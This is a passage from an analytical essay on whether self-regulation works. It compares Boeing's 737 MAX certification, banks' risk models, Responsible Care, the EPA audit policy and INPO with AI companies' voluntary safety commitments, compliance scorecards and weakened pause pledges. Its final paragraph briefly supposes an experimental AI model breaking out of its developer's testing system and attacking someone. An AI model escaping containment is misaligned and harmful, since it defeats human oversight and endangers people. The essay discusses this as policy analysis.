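Edelman's theory predicts that firms will adopt similar offices and documents regardless of their risks, and that officials will gradually stop asking what these achieve. The vaguer the rule, the more likely this is. A promise to set up internal controls, such as the one technology companies made at the White House in September 2026, leaves the companies and their advisers a great deal to define, and more than a promise to keep a model from giving working instructions for a nerve agent would.

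### Auditors check what the company made for them

Governments often respond to doubts about a company's policies by asking for an audit. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits often give less assurance than people think. Auditors cannot check everything a hospital or bank does, so they tend to check the organisation's system for checking itself. They ask whether it has a procedure, whether somebody signed the form and whether a committee saw the results.

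Organisations learn to produce records that suit this kind of inspection. Power thought this could have two results. Staff may keep the audit separate from the real work, with a special unit preparing the files while everyone else carries on as before. Or the audit may change the work for the worse, as when academics publish more papers because assessors count them.

Suppose an AI company promises that senior managers will review all tests for dangerous capabilities before each launch. An auditor can easily confirm that the managers met and that the minutes record a discussion. It is much harder to confirm that the tests would have found a dangerous capability if the model had one. The September accord calls for external auditors to assess the companies' internal controls, so its value will depend heavily on whether the auditors also examine the models.

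Power also thought that failures would strengthen auditing. After a scandal, people blame the particular auditor or the gaps in the paperwork and demand more audits. If he is right, paperwork should grow after each failure, audit reports should look clean until shortly before a disaster, and inspectors who examine the product itself should find problems that auditors missed.

Power's evidence came mostly from British institutions, and he did not compare the harm done by organisations with and without audits. Records can also be informative, since a company with no record of testing a model probably didn't test it. In the coal mines that Braithwaite studied, the hazard book was useful because a miner had walked through the mine before writing in it. Power's criticism is strongest when nobody in the chain has examined what the records describe.

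### The smallest concession that averts a law

A safeguard may work exactly as the company says and still fall well short of what the risk calls for. Economists who study pollution have modelled companies that volunteer just enough to prevent a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, set out the game in three stages:

1. Firms decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily, and cannot go back on it.
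2. Consumers see the cut and decide whether to organise and lobby for a law. If they do, the firms lobby against them, and the law's strictness depends on what each side spends.
3. Firms produce and sell their goods under whatever rules result.

A campaign for a law takes consumers time and money, so they will settle for somewhat less than they could win from the law. The firms cut just enough pollution to make a campaign not worth the trouble. If organising takes a lot of time and money, the firms need to do nothing. As it takes less, they have to offer more, but when it takes very little, consumers may want so much that the firms offer nothing and risk a law.

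Maxwell and colleagues show that this bargain can leave both sides better off, even though it sounds bad for the public. Suppose the firms have already cut some pollution. Consumers would now gain more from a campaign than if the firms had done nothing, because they would end up with less pollution overall and spend less on lobbying. If they still choose not to campaign, the voluntary cut must be worth at least as much to them as campaigning now, and therefore more than campaigning against firms that had done nothing. The firms gain too, since otherwise they would not have made the offer.

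The proof assumes that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other side's extra lobbying works. It also assumes that consumers can see what the firms have done and that the firms can't undo it. Replacing a factory's machinery comes close to meeting the last two conditions, but adjusting an AI system's filter does not, because outsiders can't easily see how well the filter works and the company can adjust it again next month.

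People can be better off with a voluntary safeguard than under the likely law and still not be well protected. Maxwell and colleagues show that lobbying produces weaker rules than would be best for society as a whole, largely because there are many consumers and each leaves the campaigning to others. A voluntary cut in pollution may be even further from the best level. They also mention a report that one chemical company used the industry's Responsible Care programme as a reason to refuse stricter practices.

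To test the theory, the researchers looked at seventeen toxic chemicals whose release no law restricted. Releases fell by 40% across the United States between 1987 and 1992. The researchers used membership in two conservation groups to gauge how likely a state was to regulate, and allowed for the possibility that pollution itself affected membership. States with more members per person had lower releases per dollar of goods the polluting industries shipped.

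The threat of a law is a plausible explanation, but people who join conservation groups may also put pressure on factories as neighbours or customers. The companies reported the releases themselves, and no figures exist from before 1987. If the explanation is right, though, pressure reduced actual pollution as well as improving the companies' image.

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* offers more direct evidence that modest concessions change minds. It reports experiments in which voters, activists and government officials learned about voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict rules, especially when every company in the industry had joined. This suggests that an accord signed by all the leading companies would reduce demand for a law more than the same promise from one of them.

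### How much will a threat buy?

In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, Segerson and Miceli (1998) consider a regulator that bargains directly with a polluter while a law remains possible. They conclude that with one firm, there is always an agreement that benefits both sides, and that the agreement is generally stronger when a law is more likely. With several firms, each may hope the others will do enough to satisfy the government, and the agreement may never happen.

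An example with invented numbers shows how the size of the threat matters. Suppose each unit of harm reduction is worth $20 million to the public, and q units cost the firm q² million dollars, so each further unit costs more than the last. The best law would require 10 units, which would cost the firm $100 million and give society a net gain of $100 million.

If the law has a 25% chance of passing, the firm expects to pay $25 million, so it would accept any agreement of up to 5 units. The government expects a net gain of $25 million from the law, so it would accept any agreement that gains it at least as much, which means about 1.3 units or more. Where they settle between those limits depends on who bargains better.

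| Chance of the law | Least the government would accept | Most the firm would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 units | 5 units |
| 4% | 0.2 units | 2 units |

When the chance of a law drops from 25% to 4%, the most the firm will accept falls by more than half, although the product is just as dangerous. The clearest prediction of these models is that voluntary safeguards should strengthen or weaken with the prospects of legislation. On this view, the weak prospects for a federal AI law in the autumn of 2026 were a reason to expect modest promises. But any agreement in the range is at least as good for society as relying on the chance of a law, and much of the range is better. This is because the first units of harm reduction cost little, and the agreement delivers them with certainty.

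A firm can also weaken the threat of a law by volunteering some safeguards before bargaining starts. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, assume that a regulator can make a law more likely through efforts such as gathering evidence for legislators. In the example above, a firm that volunteers 2 units at the start reduces what society would gain from the law from $100 million to $64 million, so the regulator has less reason to work for it. Fleckinger and Glachant find that volunteering early makes society worse off if a voluntary agreement follows, but better off if the regulator's only option is a law.

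The result depends on the order of events. Fleckinger and Glachant note that the result was the opposite in an earlier model, where the government tries to legislate first and offers a subsidised agreement only if that fails. AI companies published frontier safety frameworks before the White House accord, which is closer to the order that worried Fleckinger and Glachant. However, they assume that the regulator wants the best outcome for society and is willing to work for a law, and these assumptions may not hold for a real government.

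Other models are less favourable to voluntary deals. *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement* (Glachant, 2004) finds that non-binding agreements never achieve the best level of protection, though they sometimes do better than a law that lobbyists have weakened. *Environmental Regulation through Voluntary Agreements* (Hansen, 1997) could not rule out agreements that raise the industry's costs and leave society worse off.

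### Can a symbol acquire real power?

When a company opens a safety office to please a government, the people it hires may take safety more seriously than the managers who hired them, and they can tell those managers that the government is watching. Edelman herself recognised that equal opportunity officers sometimes became advocates for the employees they were there to help.

The best evidence comes from the field that made her sceptical. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) followed 708 American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to see which diversity programmes led to more women and Black people in management. Diversity training did little, while workplaces that made a particular person or committee responsible for progress saw the broadest gains, and some of their other programmes also worked better. So an office can be more than a symbol, and its authority seems to matter more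 than the company's reason for creating it.

Public promises can also bind companies. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and from the late 1990s it used this power against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Many of these policies were voluntary, but a company that posted one to look responsible could still face a government order for breaking it.

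Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan (2011) interviewed corporate privacy officers and found that the FTC's unpredictability had strengthened the officers' position within their companies. Because nobody could say exactly what the commission would object to next, managers asked the officers for advice instead of handing them a checklist. The interviewees were leading figures in their field, so less influential officers might have described something different. In Edelman's cases, a vague law had let employers decide what compliance meant, but here vagueness made companies more careful, probably because an active regulator kept bringing new cases.

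## Did safeguards track risk in industries that wrote their own safety rules?

Aircraft makers, banks, chemical companies and nuclear operators have all taken over part of their own regulation, hoping to get faster approvals, lower capital requirements, smaller fines or fewer new laws in return. Their safeguards are easier to judge than those of AI companies because researchers can count crashes, loan defaults, toxic releases and reactor shutdowns. Companies had more control in some of these industries than in others. Boeing mainly checked its aircraft against government standards, while the chemical companies also wrote the standards.

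### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets US safety standards for aircraft, and for more than fifty years it has let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking. In 2005 it created a programme that delegates this work to whole companies. Boeing appointed and paid about 1,500 authorised representatives, who approved its designs on the FAA's behalf. Under this arrangement the FAA needed fewer staff and Boeing could expect quicker decisions. It resembles the internal compliance group in enforced self-regulation, except that Boeing's representatives often had no duty to tell the regulator about a hazard they noticed.

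In 2013, the FAA delegated to Boeing 28 of the 87 certification tasks for a new aircraft, the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The FAA was supposed to keep control of anything new or critical to safety. But the office that oversaw Boeing had only about 45 people, 24 of them engineers, and it eventually delegated the safety documents on new software called MCAS.

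MCAS could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot, and it relied on a single sensor. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading on a Lion Air flight triggered it more than 20 times before the pilots lost control. An Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in much the same way five months later. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

People at Boeing had seen signs of trouble years earlier. In 2012, a company test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and described the result as catastrophic. Federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four. In 2013, employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training. One of the authorised representatives agreed to this. Another asked in 2015 whether a single failed sensor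 could trigger MCAS. The House committee found no evidence that the representatives told the FAA about any of this.

In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail at low speed. Within hours, it asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. If oversight had tracked risk, it would have become stricter at this point, but the FAA was handing more of the checking over to Boeing.

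Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers who dealt directly with a contact at the agency. The new system placed Boeing managers between the representatives and the FAA. When Boeing surveyed its representatives in 2016, 39% of those who replied perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

The FAA's own inspections did not make up for this. In 2015, the Transportation Department's inspector general had found that they often caught paperwork errors instead of problems that could disable a critical system, much as Power would have predicted. A month before the FAA approved the MAX, unions representing its engineers warned that audits after certification would probably miss unsafe features.

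Boeing also had little to fear from fines. In a settlement that took effect in 2016, it paid $12 million to resolve 13 investigations into its aircraft programmes, and risked another $24 million if it failed to improve. It made more than $80 billion in gross profits over the period when most of the violations occurred. By June 2019, the FAA had not demanded any of the extra money, although Boeing had reportedly missed some of its obligations. Boeing later agreed to pay another $1.21 million to settle two cases of undue pressure on representatives, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

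The House report is limited evidence about delegation in general, because Democratic staff wrote it and looked only at Boeing, after two crashes. Nobody knows how many dangerous designs Boeing's representatives caught. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft, and US airlines had only one passenger death from 2010 to 2018, so heavy delegation is compatible with very safe flying.

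However, the Department of Transportation's inspector general (DOT OIG) reached similar conclusions about the MAX in 2021. The FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Dowling (2021) reported in *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process* that some Boeing engineers had approved designs they had worked on themselves.

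Reform has been slow. A 2020 law allowed larger fines for pressuring representatives and set up an expert panel to review delegation. In its final report, *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, the panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated unit had made interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoffs. By June 2026, the FAA had completed all but two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations from 2021. One of the two was to update its rule on adding new technology, such as MCAS, to existing aircraft models.

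Manufacturing has been a problem too. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in mid-air. Later that year, the inspector general published *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues Are Not Effective* (2024). The FAA accepted all 16 of the report's recommendations, according to Flying's *DOT Audit*.

In 2019, the FAA stopped Boeing from certifying finished MAX aircraft as safe to fly, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA certified aircraft in alternating weeks. After eight months of data showed comparable findings from both, the FAA (2026) returned the job to Boeing from 20 July 2026. The FAA had also raised the limit on MAX production from 38 aircraft a month to 47, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

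Having Boeing and the FAA take turns is a good way to test self-certification, because both judged aircraft from the same factories over the same months. But Boeing knew about the comparison and had a lot to gain from doing well. The trial also covered only the final check on each aircraft, whereas the MCAS failure happened when Boeing and the FAA approved the design.

In November 2026, the FAA ordered inspections of 787s because records of some production checks were missing, which raised concerns that lightning could ignite a fuel tank (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*). The same month, the inspector general opened another audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers (Focal News, 2026, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*). Seven years after the second crash, it is still uncertain whether the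 stricter checks will last once the attention that led to them fades.

### Banks' own estimates of risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Basel II, an international agreement that Germany applied from 2007, let banks use their own models to work out how much capital each loan needed. The central banks and supervisors on the Basel Committee wrote the formula for calculating capital. Each bank estimated how likely its borrowers were to default, using models that national supervisors approved. A bank with low estimates could hold less capital against each loan and lend more with the same capital.

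The formula estimates the losses in a year so bad that it should come only once in a thousand years. For a loan of €100 million to a large company, with 2.5 years to run and a 45% loss if the borrower defaults, it gives these results:

| Bank's estimate of the chance of default in a year | Capital required |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | €5.6m |
| 1% | €7.4m |
| 1.5% | €8.4m |
| 2% | €9.2m |

Under the standard approach, which did not use the bank's model, the same loan to a company without a credit rating would require €8 million of capital whatever the risk. The argument for using models was that this flat requirement gave banks a reason to choose riskier borrowers, whose loans paid more interest but required no more capital.

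German banks moved their loans to the new model-based system in stages, so for several years some loans remained under the standard approach. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, used detailed loan data to compare the two groups. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that banks' regulatory estimates of default were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual default rates. A bank that put the chance of default at 1% when it was actually 1.5% to 2% would hold an eighth to a fifth less capital than the formula called for.

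Loans made under the models also defaulted more often than the others and lost more money, even though banks held less capital against them. Behn and colleagues also found that banks understated risk more when they had more to gain from it, and that they charged higher interest on loans made under the models. Banks seem to have had a fairly good idea of the risk when they set the interest rate, and to have given the regulator a lower figure. Honest mistakes could explain some of the gap, because the financial crisis began soon after Basel II took effect and most forecasts made in good times would have looked too optimistic, but a recession should affect both groups of loans.

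This is some of the best evidence from these industries, but banks did not adopt the models at random. Large banks were more likely to use them, and each bank planned the order in which it moved its loans. Comparing loans within the same bank removes differences between banks, but not every difference between loans moved early and loans moved late.

With that caveat, the safeguard did badly. Capital requirements followed estimated risk much more closely than actual risk. Large banks gained at the expense of smaller ones that didn't use models, so some lending moved to the banks with the most control over their own risk estimates. In a research brief, also called *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn and colleagues wrote that financial institutions' total credit risk had risen, and argued for simpler rules.

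As a compromise, the Basel Committee agreed in 2017 that a bank using models must eventually hold at least 72.5% of the capital that the standard approach would require. This limits how much a bank can gain by understating its risk, but a bank above that minimum still has a reason to do so.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant part-owned by the American company Union Carbide killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The US chemical industry's trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a set of codes it wrote on matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport. Every member had to promise to follow the codes, and for more than a decade each company assessed its own progress. The companies hoped for a better reputation and fewer new laws.

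Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) studied about 3,600 chemical plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each plant's toxic releases by how harmful the chemicals were, then compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of its size and industry. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to join Responsible Care. After joining, they improved more slowly than companies outside the programme. King and Lenox noted that the association running the programme had not expelled any member for failing to follow its codes.

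A simple comparison like this cannot show that the programme slowed companies' improvement. Dirtier companies might have improved slowly anyway, perhaps because they had older plants. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to address this with instrumental variables, which are factors that affect whether a company joins but should not otherwise affect pollution at its plants. Their instruments included the regulatory pressure on the company as a whole. Their data covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001.

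Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase set members back roughly four years. This may be because a company could benefit from the industry's better reputation without paying to reduce its own pollution.

The estimate would be wrong if the pressure on a company used as an instrument also changed how its managers ran each plant, and nobody can fully test whether it did. Companies also report their own toxic releases. If Responsible Care made members measure those releases more carefully, their reported pollution would rise even if their actual pollution did not.

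Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied accidents and got a very different result, estimating that Responsible Care prevented about three a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its workers and attracts news coverage, whereas a slow release of chemicals mostly harms people outside the plant. So the programme may have helped reduce the risk that companies already had strong reasons to reduce, while doing little or nothing for their neighbours' air and water.

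The most important test of Responsible Care is whether it reduced measured harm. It seems not to have reduced pollution, but it may have reduced accidents. The program's own records could not have shown this difference, and in the mid-2000s the association began to require outside certification.

### Reporting your own violations to the EPA

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its audit policy in 1995. Congress and the agency wrote the rules, and companies looked for their own violations. A company that found a violation, reported it promptly, fixed it and took steps to prevent another could avoid most of the fine. The EPA excluded repeat violations and those that had caused serious harm.

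A pollution fine recovers the money a company saved by breaking the rule and adds a further amount as punishment. Suppose a factory saved $40,000 by delaying a repair and would normally pay another $100,000 as punishment. If the factory found the violation through a systematic audit, the EPA would waive the whole $100,000. If the factory found it some other way, the EPA would waive 75% of that amount, leaving a total fine of $65,000. In either case the agency could still demand the $40,000, so companies had little to gain by breaking the rule first and confessing later.

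A company that used the policy also promised to keep policing itself. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to see whether, and under what conditions, sites that made this promise went on to comply better. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to do so if they had made the promise under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record of obeying the law.

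The finding about threats seems to conflict with the one about surveillance. Short and Toffel think that an explicit threat can crowd out a manager's sense that obeying the law is right, while regular inspections reinforce it. Braithwaite saw something similar in nursing homes. But regulators presumably threaten the sites that worry them most, whose managers might have broken their promises even without a threat. Short and Toffel accounted for past violations, but they could not observe everything that inspectors knew.

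In a second study, Toffel and Short (2011) found that companies that voluntarily reported violations later complied better and improved their environmental performance. Regulators had also started to inspect these companies less often because they took the reports as a sign of good faith, and on average that trust seems to have been justified.

Extending this finding very far would be risky. If a company keeps its promise because it is inspected often, an agency that rewards the promise with fewer inspections may gradually undo the promise's effect. A company that understood this could report a minor problem to get inspectors to look elsewhere.

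Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico (2004) compared violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found itself. Their evidence suggests that the disclosed violations were typically minor, and more often involved missing paperwork than actual emissions. This does not contradict Toffel and Short, because a company that starts looking for paperwork errors may also fix a leaking valve. But it does make the number of disclosures a poor guide to how much pollution the policy prevented.

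The main obstacle to a firmer conclusion is that companies chose whether to report violations. Toffel and Short compared companies that reported with similar ones that did not, but a company that had just hired a conscientious environmental manager might both report old violations and pollute less, and it would have polluted less even without the policy. So the audit policy probably passes the test of measured harm, at least for sites that inspectors visited often, but it is unclear what these companies would have done without it.

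### Nuclear operators inspecting one another

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, US electricity companies realised that an accident at one badly run plant could shut down the whole industry. By the end of the year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It wrote operating standards and sent teams, which included experienced staff from other companies, to inspect each plant every year or two. Joseph Rees's history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the danger the companies shared.

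INPO graded every plant and kept its reports confidential, so plant staff could speak fairly openly. At an annual meeting, chief executives learned in front of their peers who had done well or badly. The grades also affected companies' premiums at the insurer they jointly owned. Since 1975, federal law has required every reactor operator to contribute if an accident at any US plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers.

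The companies gained some freedom from government rules. In 1985 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, accepted INPO's accreditation of training programmes instead of writing its own detailed requirements. But the NRC kept inspectors at every plant and the power to close plants.

INPO needed that power behind it. Its teams criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's managers did little. In 1987, the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the board of the plant's owner a scathing assessment of the company's management, and top executives left. Rees presents this as the point when other companies began to take INPO more seriously.

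The plants did run much better in the following years. The typical US reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. Each shutdown strains equipment and is a sign that something has gone wrong. Reactors produced 56% of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000.

Rees relied on interviews and documents, and could not estimate how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Every US nuclear operator had joined, so he had no outsiders to compare them with, and the NRC had tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. Companies also had a commercial reason to avoid shutdowns, because an idle reactor earns nothing. Catherine Hausman (2014) studied what happened when about half of US reactors passed from regulated utilities to companies that sold power on the open market. Safety did not get worse, and by some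 measures it improved, even as the reactors produced more electricity. The profit motive may therefore account for some of the improvement that people credit to INPO.

Shutdowns are also an imperfect proxy for the harm that matters most. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. INPO had been inspecting the plant for two decades. Its reports are secret, so outsiders can't easily check whether its teams missed the warning signs or the company ignored them.

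Even so, INPO is arguably the best example of self-regulation that lasted, since it was still inspecting plants more than forty years after the accident that led to its creation. Every American operator was a member, so there was also little room for the danger to shift to one outside it.

### Surveillance, sanctions, peers and shared liability

| | Surveillance | Sanctions | Peer pressure | Shared liability |
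|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing before the crashes | About 45 FAA staff for 1,500 company representatives | Fines tiny beside profits | Little | None |
| Bank models | Supervisors approved the models, but true default rates took years to emerge | Seldom a match for the capital saved | Little | Weak, as governments rescued some banks |
| Responsible Care | Companies assessed themselves | No expulsions by 2000 | Some, through the association | Reputation only |
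| EPA audit policy | Government inspections, varying from site to site | Fines, reduced for companies that confessed | Competitors' inspections mattered | None |
| INPO | Peer inspections as well as government inspectors on site | Closure by the NRC, higher insurance costs | Strong | Strong, partly by law |

The evidence for surveillance is the most direct, because Short and Toffel could compare closely watched sites with others under the same policy. Surveillance also has to cover whatever causes the harm. The FAA inspected Boeing regularly, but its inspectors often found paperwork errors, and supervisors who examined the banks' models approved ones that later understated defaults.

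The effect of sanctions is harder to assess. INPO became more effective after the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant, while EPA commitments made under threat were less likely to last. Both could be true if companies respond well to a regulator they know can punish them, but badly to one that threatens punishment unless they make a particular promise. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect something like this. But Peach Bottom is only one plant, and the EPA result may reflect which companies the agency chose to threaten.

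Peer pressure had little effect by itself. Chemical companies shared a reputation just as nuclear operators did, and the industry still had members that polluted more than outsiders. The nuclear industry made it harder for one company to take advantage of the others by inspecting every plant, telling each chief executive the results and charging badly run plants more for insurance. It also helped that most of the companies sold power in different regions, so they could share what they knew without helping a competitor.

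Comparing these industries cannot show whether shared liability was the most important difference or added very little, because only the nuclear operators had much of it, and they also had inspections, penalties and peer pressure.

The companies' own losses may matter as much as any of the four. Reactor shutdowns and chemical plant explosions both cost the operator money. Shutdowns became less common, and so did explosions if Finger and Gamper-Rabindran are right. But banks saved money by understating the chance of default, and chemical companies usually did by not reducing their toxic releases. Boeing fits this pattern less well, because the crashes cost it many billions of dollars and the prospect of such losses had not been enough to make it fix MCAS. Its managers had a schedule to meet every day, and in 2016 a crash must have seemed very unlikely.

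## Have AI companies kept their safety promises to governments, and does enforcement help?

Researchers can't yet count AI disasters the way they count reactor shutdowns, so most of the evidence about AI companies concerns whether they kept their promises to governments. The best-studied promises date from July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. These were public promises with no direct legal penalty for breaking them. Eight more companies signed on that September, and Apple did in July 2024.

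The signatories promised to attack their own models to find dangerous abilities (red-teaming) and to share information about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without its classifiers. The other commitments were to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated images and sound, publish each model's abilities and limits, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

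In 2023 the White House had little to threaten the companies with except future rules. Congress was holding hearings on AI, and President Biden's staff were working on an executive order. The companies' voluntary commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force. Biden's order followed in October and required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The voluntary commitments survived, but companies had less reason to fear the consequences of ignoring them.

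South Korea and Britain obtained more specific promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty companies eventually signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, and explain what it would do if a model reached one. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Britain had said it was in no hurry to legislate, but the European Union (EU) gave its binding AI Act final approval on the day the summit opened.

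Publishing a framework is probably the easiest of the Seoul promises to keep, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of the 20 signatories had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories.

### Checking the White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the commitments. For example, they split the promise to protect model weights into three questions about cybersecurity, detecting insider threats, and limiting which staff can access the weights. Two researchers separately scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

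| Company | Indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The average was 53%, but it varied enormously from one commitment to another. Labelling AI-generated content came top with 92%, although many companies passed only because they make no images or sound. Among the eight that do, the average was 84%. Protecting model weights came bottom with 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives a figure of 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and nobody scored above 66.7%.)

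A score of zero means that the researchers found no adequate evidence in what the company had published by the end of 2024. They did not use leaks, news reports or outside analysis. A company may protect its model weights well but not publish how, because the details would help attackers. That reason doesn't apply to rewards for outsiders who report flaws, where the average score was 34%, because outsiders need to know about a reward before they can try to claim it.

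Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps to advertise them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored the point for sharing non-public information with the government, because they had signed testing agreements with the body that later became CAISI. If theft of a powerful model is among the worst dangers on the list, companies did not document their safeguards most thoroughly where the expected harm was greatest.

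Some of the points were also easy to earn, because Wang and colleagues credited any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company did something else that undermined it. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

The scores don't show how much the commitments changed the companies' behavior. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%, although both groups had more than 15 months to act. The researchers suspect the commitments suited the first group's existing business better. If so, much of the White House's apparent success came from companies that were already doing what they promised. The researchers want future signatories to publish a report after six months, partly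 so that outsiders can see whether anything changed.

### Scorecards from 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is a broader assessment in which seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with C and Meta with D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed.

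These grades depend on what the panel thinks a responsible company would do, which is often more than the company promised. The institute campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, and one panel member runs a group that lobbies for AI regulation. Changes over time are a little easier to interpret, because most of the indicators stayed the same. Of the eight companies in the previous edition, four got worse grades, three kept the same grade and only Meta improved. However, the institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, which could have lowered some grades by themselves.

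Mistral ranked last and is based in the EU, but the EU could not yet fine AI developers for breaking the relevant rules when the panel's evidence ended. Its ranking is therefore only weak evidence against the idea that strict law makes companies more careful.

It is often hard to tell whether a company has followed its safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, which the researchers partly excuse because AI risk management is new. They found the commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would do or to check afterwards whether it had done it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that few outsiders have assessed compliance and that no standard audit exists.

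### Companies rewrite their own promises

A company can also avoid breaking a promise by changing it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework classifies models by how dangerous they are. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it adjust the framework's requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

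Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace of development. It also said that tests often leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that a single company could not realistically meet some of the highest security requirements.

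The Future of Life Institute's panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the panel believes this has undermined frameworks across the industry. The panel wants Anthropic to restore its earlier commitment.

The companies' argument about rivals has some merit, because people can switch to another company when one blocks them. Suppose again, with invented numbers, that 100 people a month want attack code, but that two companies have models that can write it.

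| People who get the code | Rival has no classifier | Rival has a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| **Company has no classifier** | 100 | 90 |
| **Company has a classifier** | 90 | 10 |

The company's classifier stops 80 people from getting the code if the rival also has one, but only 10 if it doesn't. So a company that relaxes its safeguards after a rival has done so adds less to the danger than it might seem. But the company decides for itself whether the rival's safeguards are comparable. If two companies distrust each other's safeguards, both can relax their own and 100 people get the code, when both companies would have preferred 10. This gives a company good reason to want a law that also binds its competitors.

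The argument is much weaker for accidents. A clause about competitors makes sense for safeguards against misuse, because attackers can use a rival's model instead. But if an experimental model breaks out of its developer's own testing system and attacks somebody, a rival's carelessness does not reduce the damage, so it is a poor reason to relax containment.

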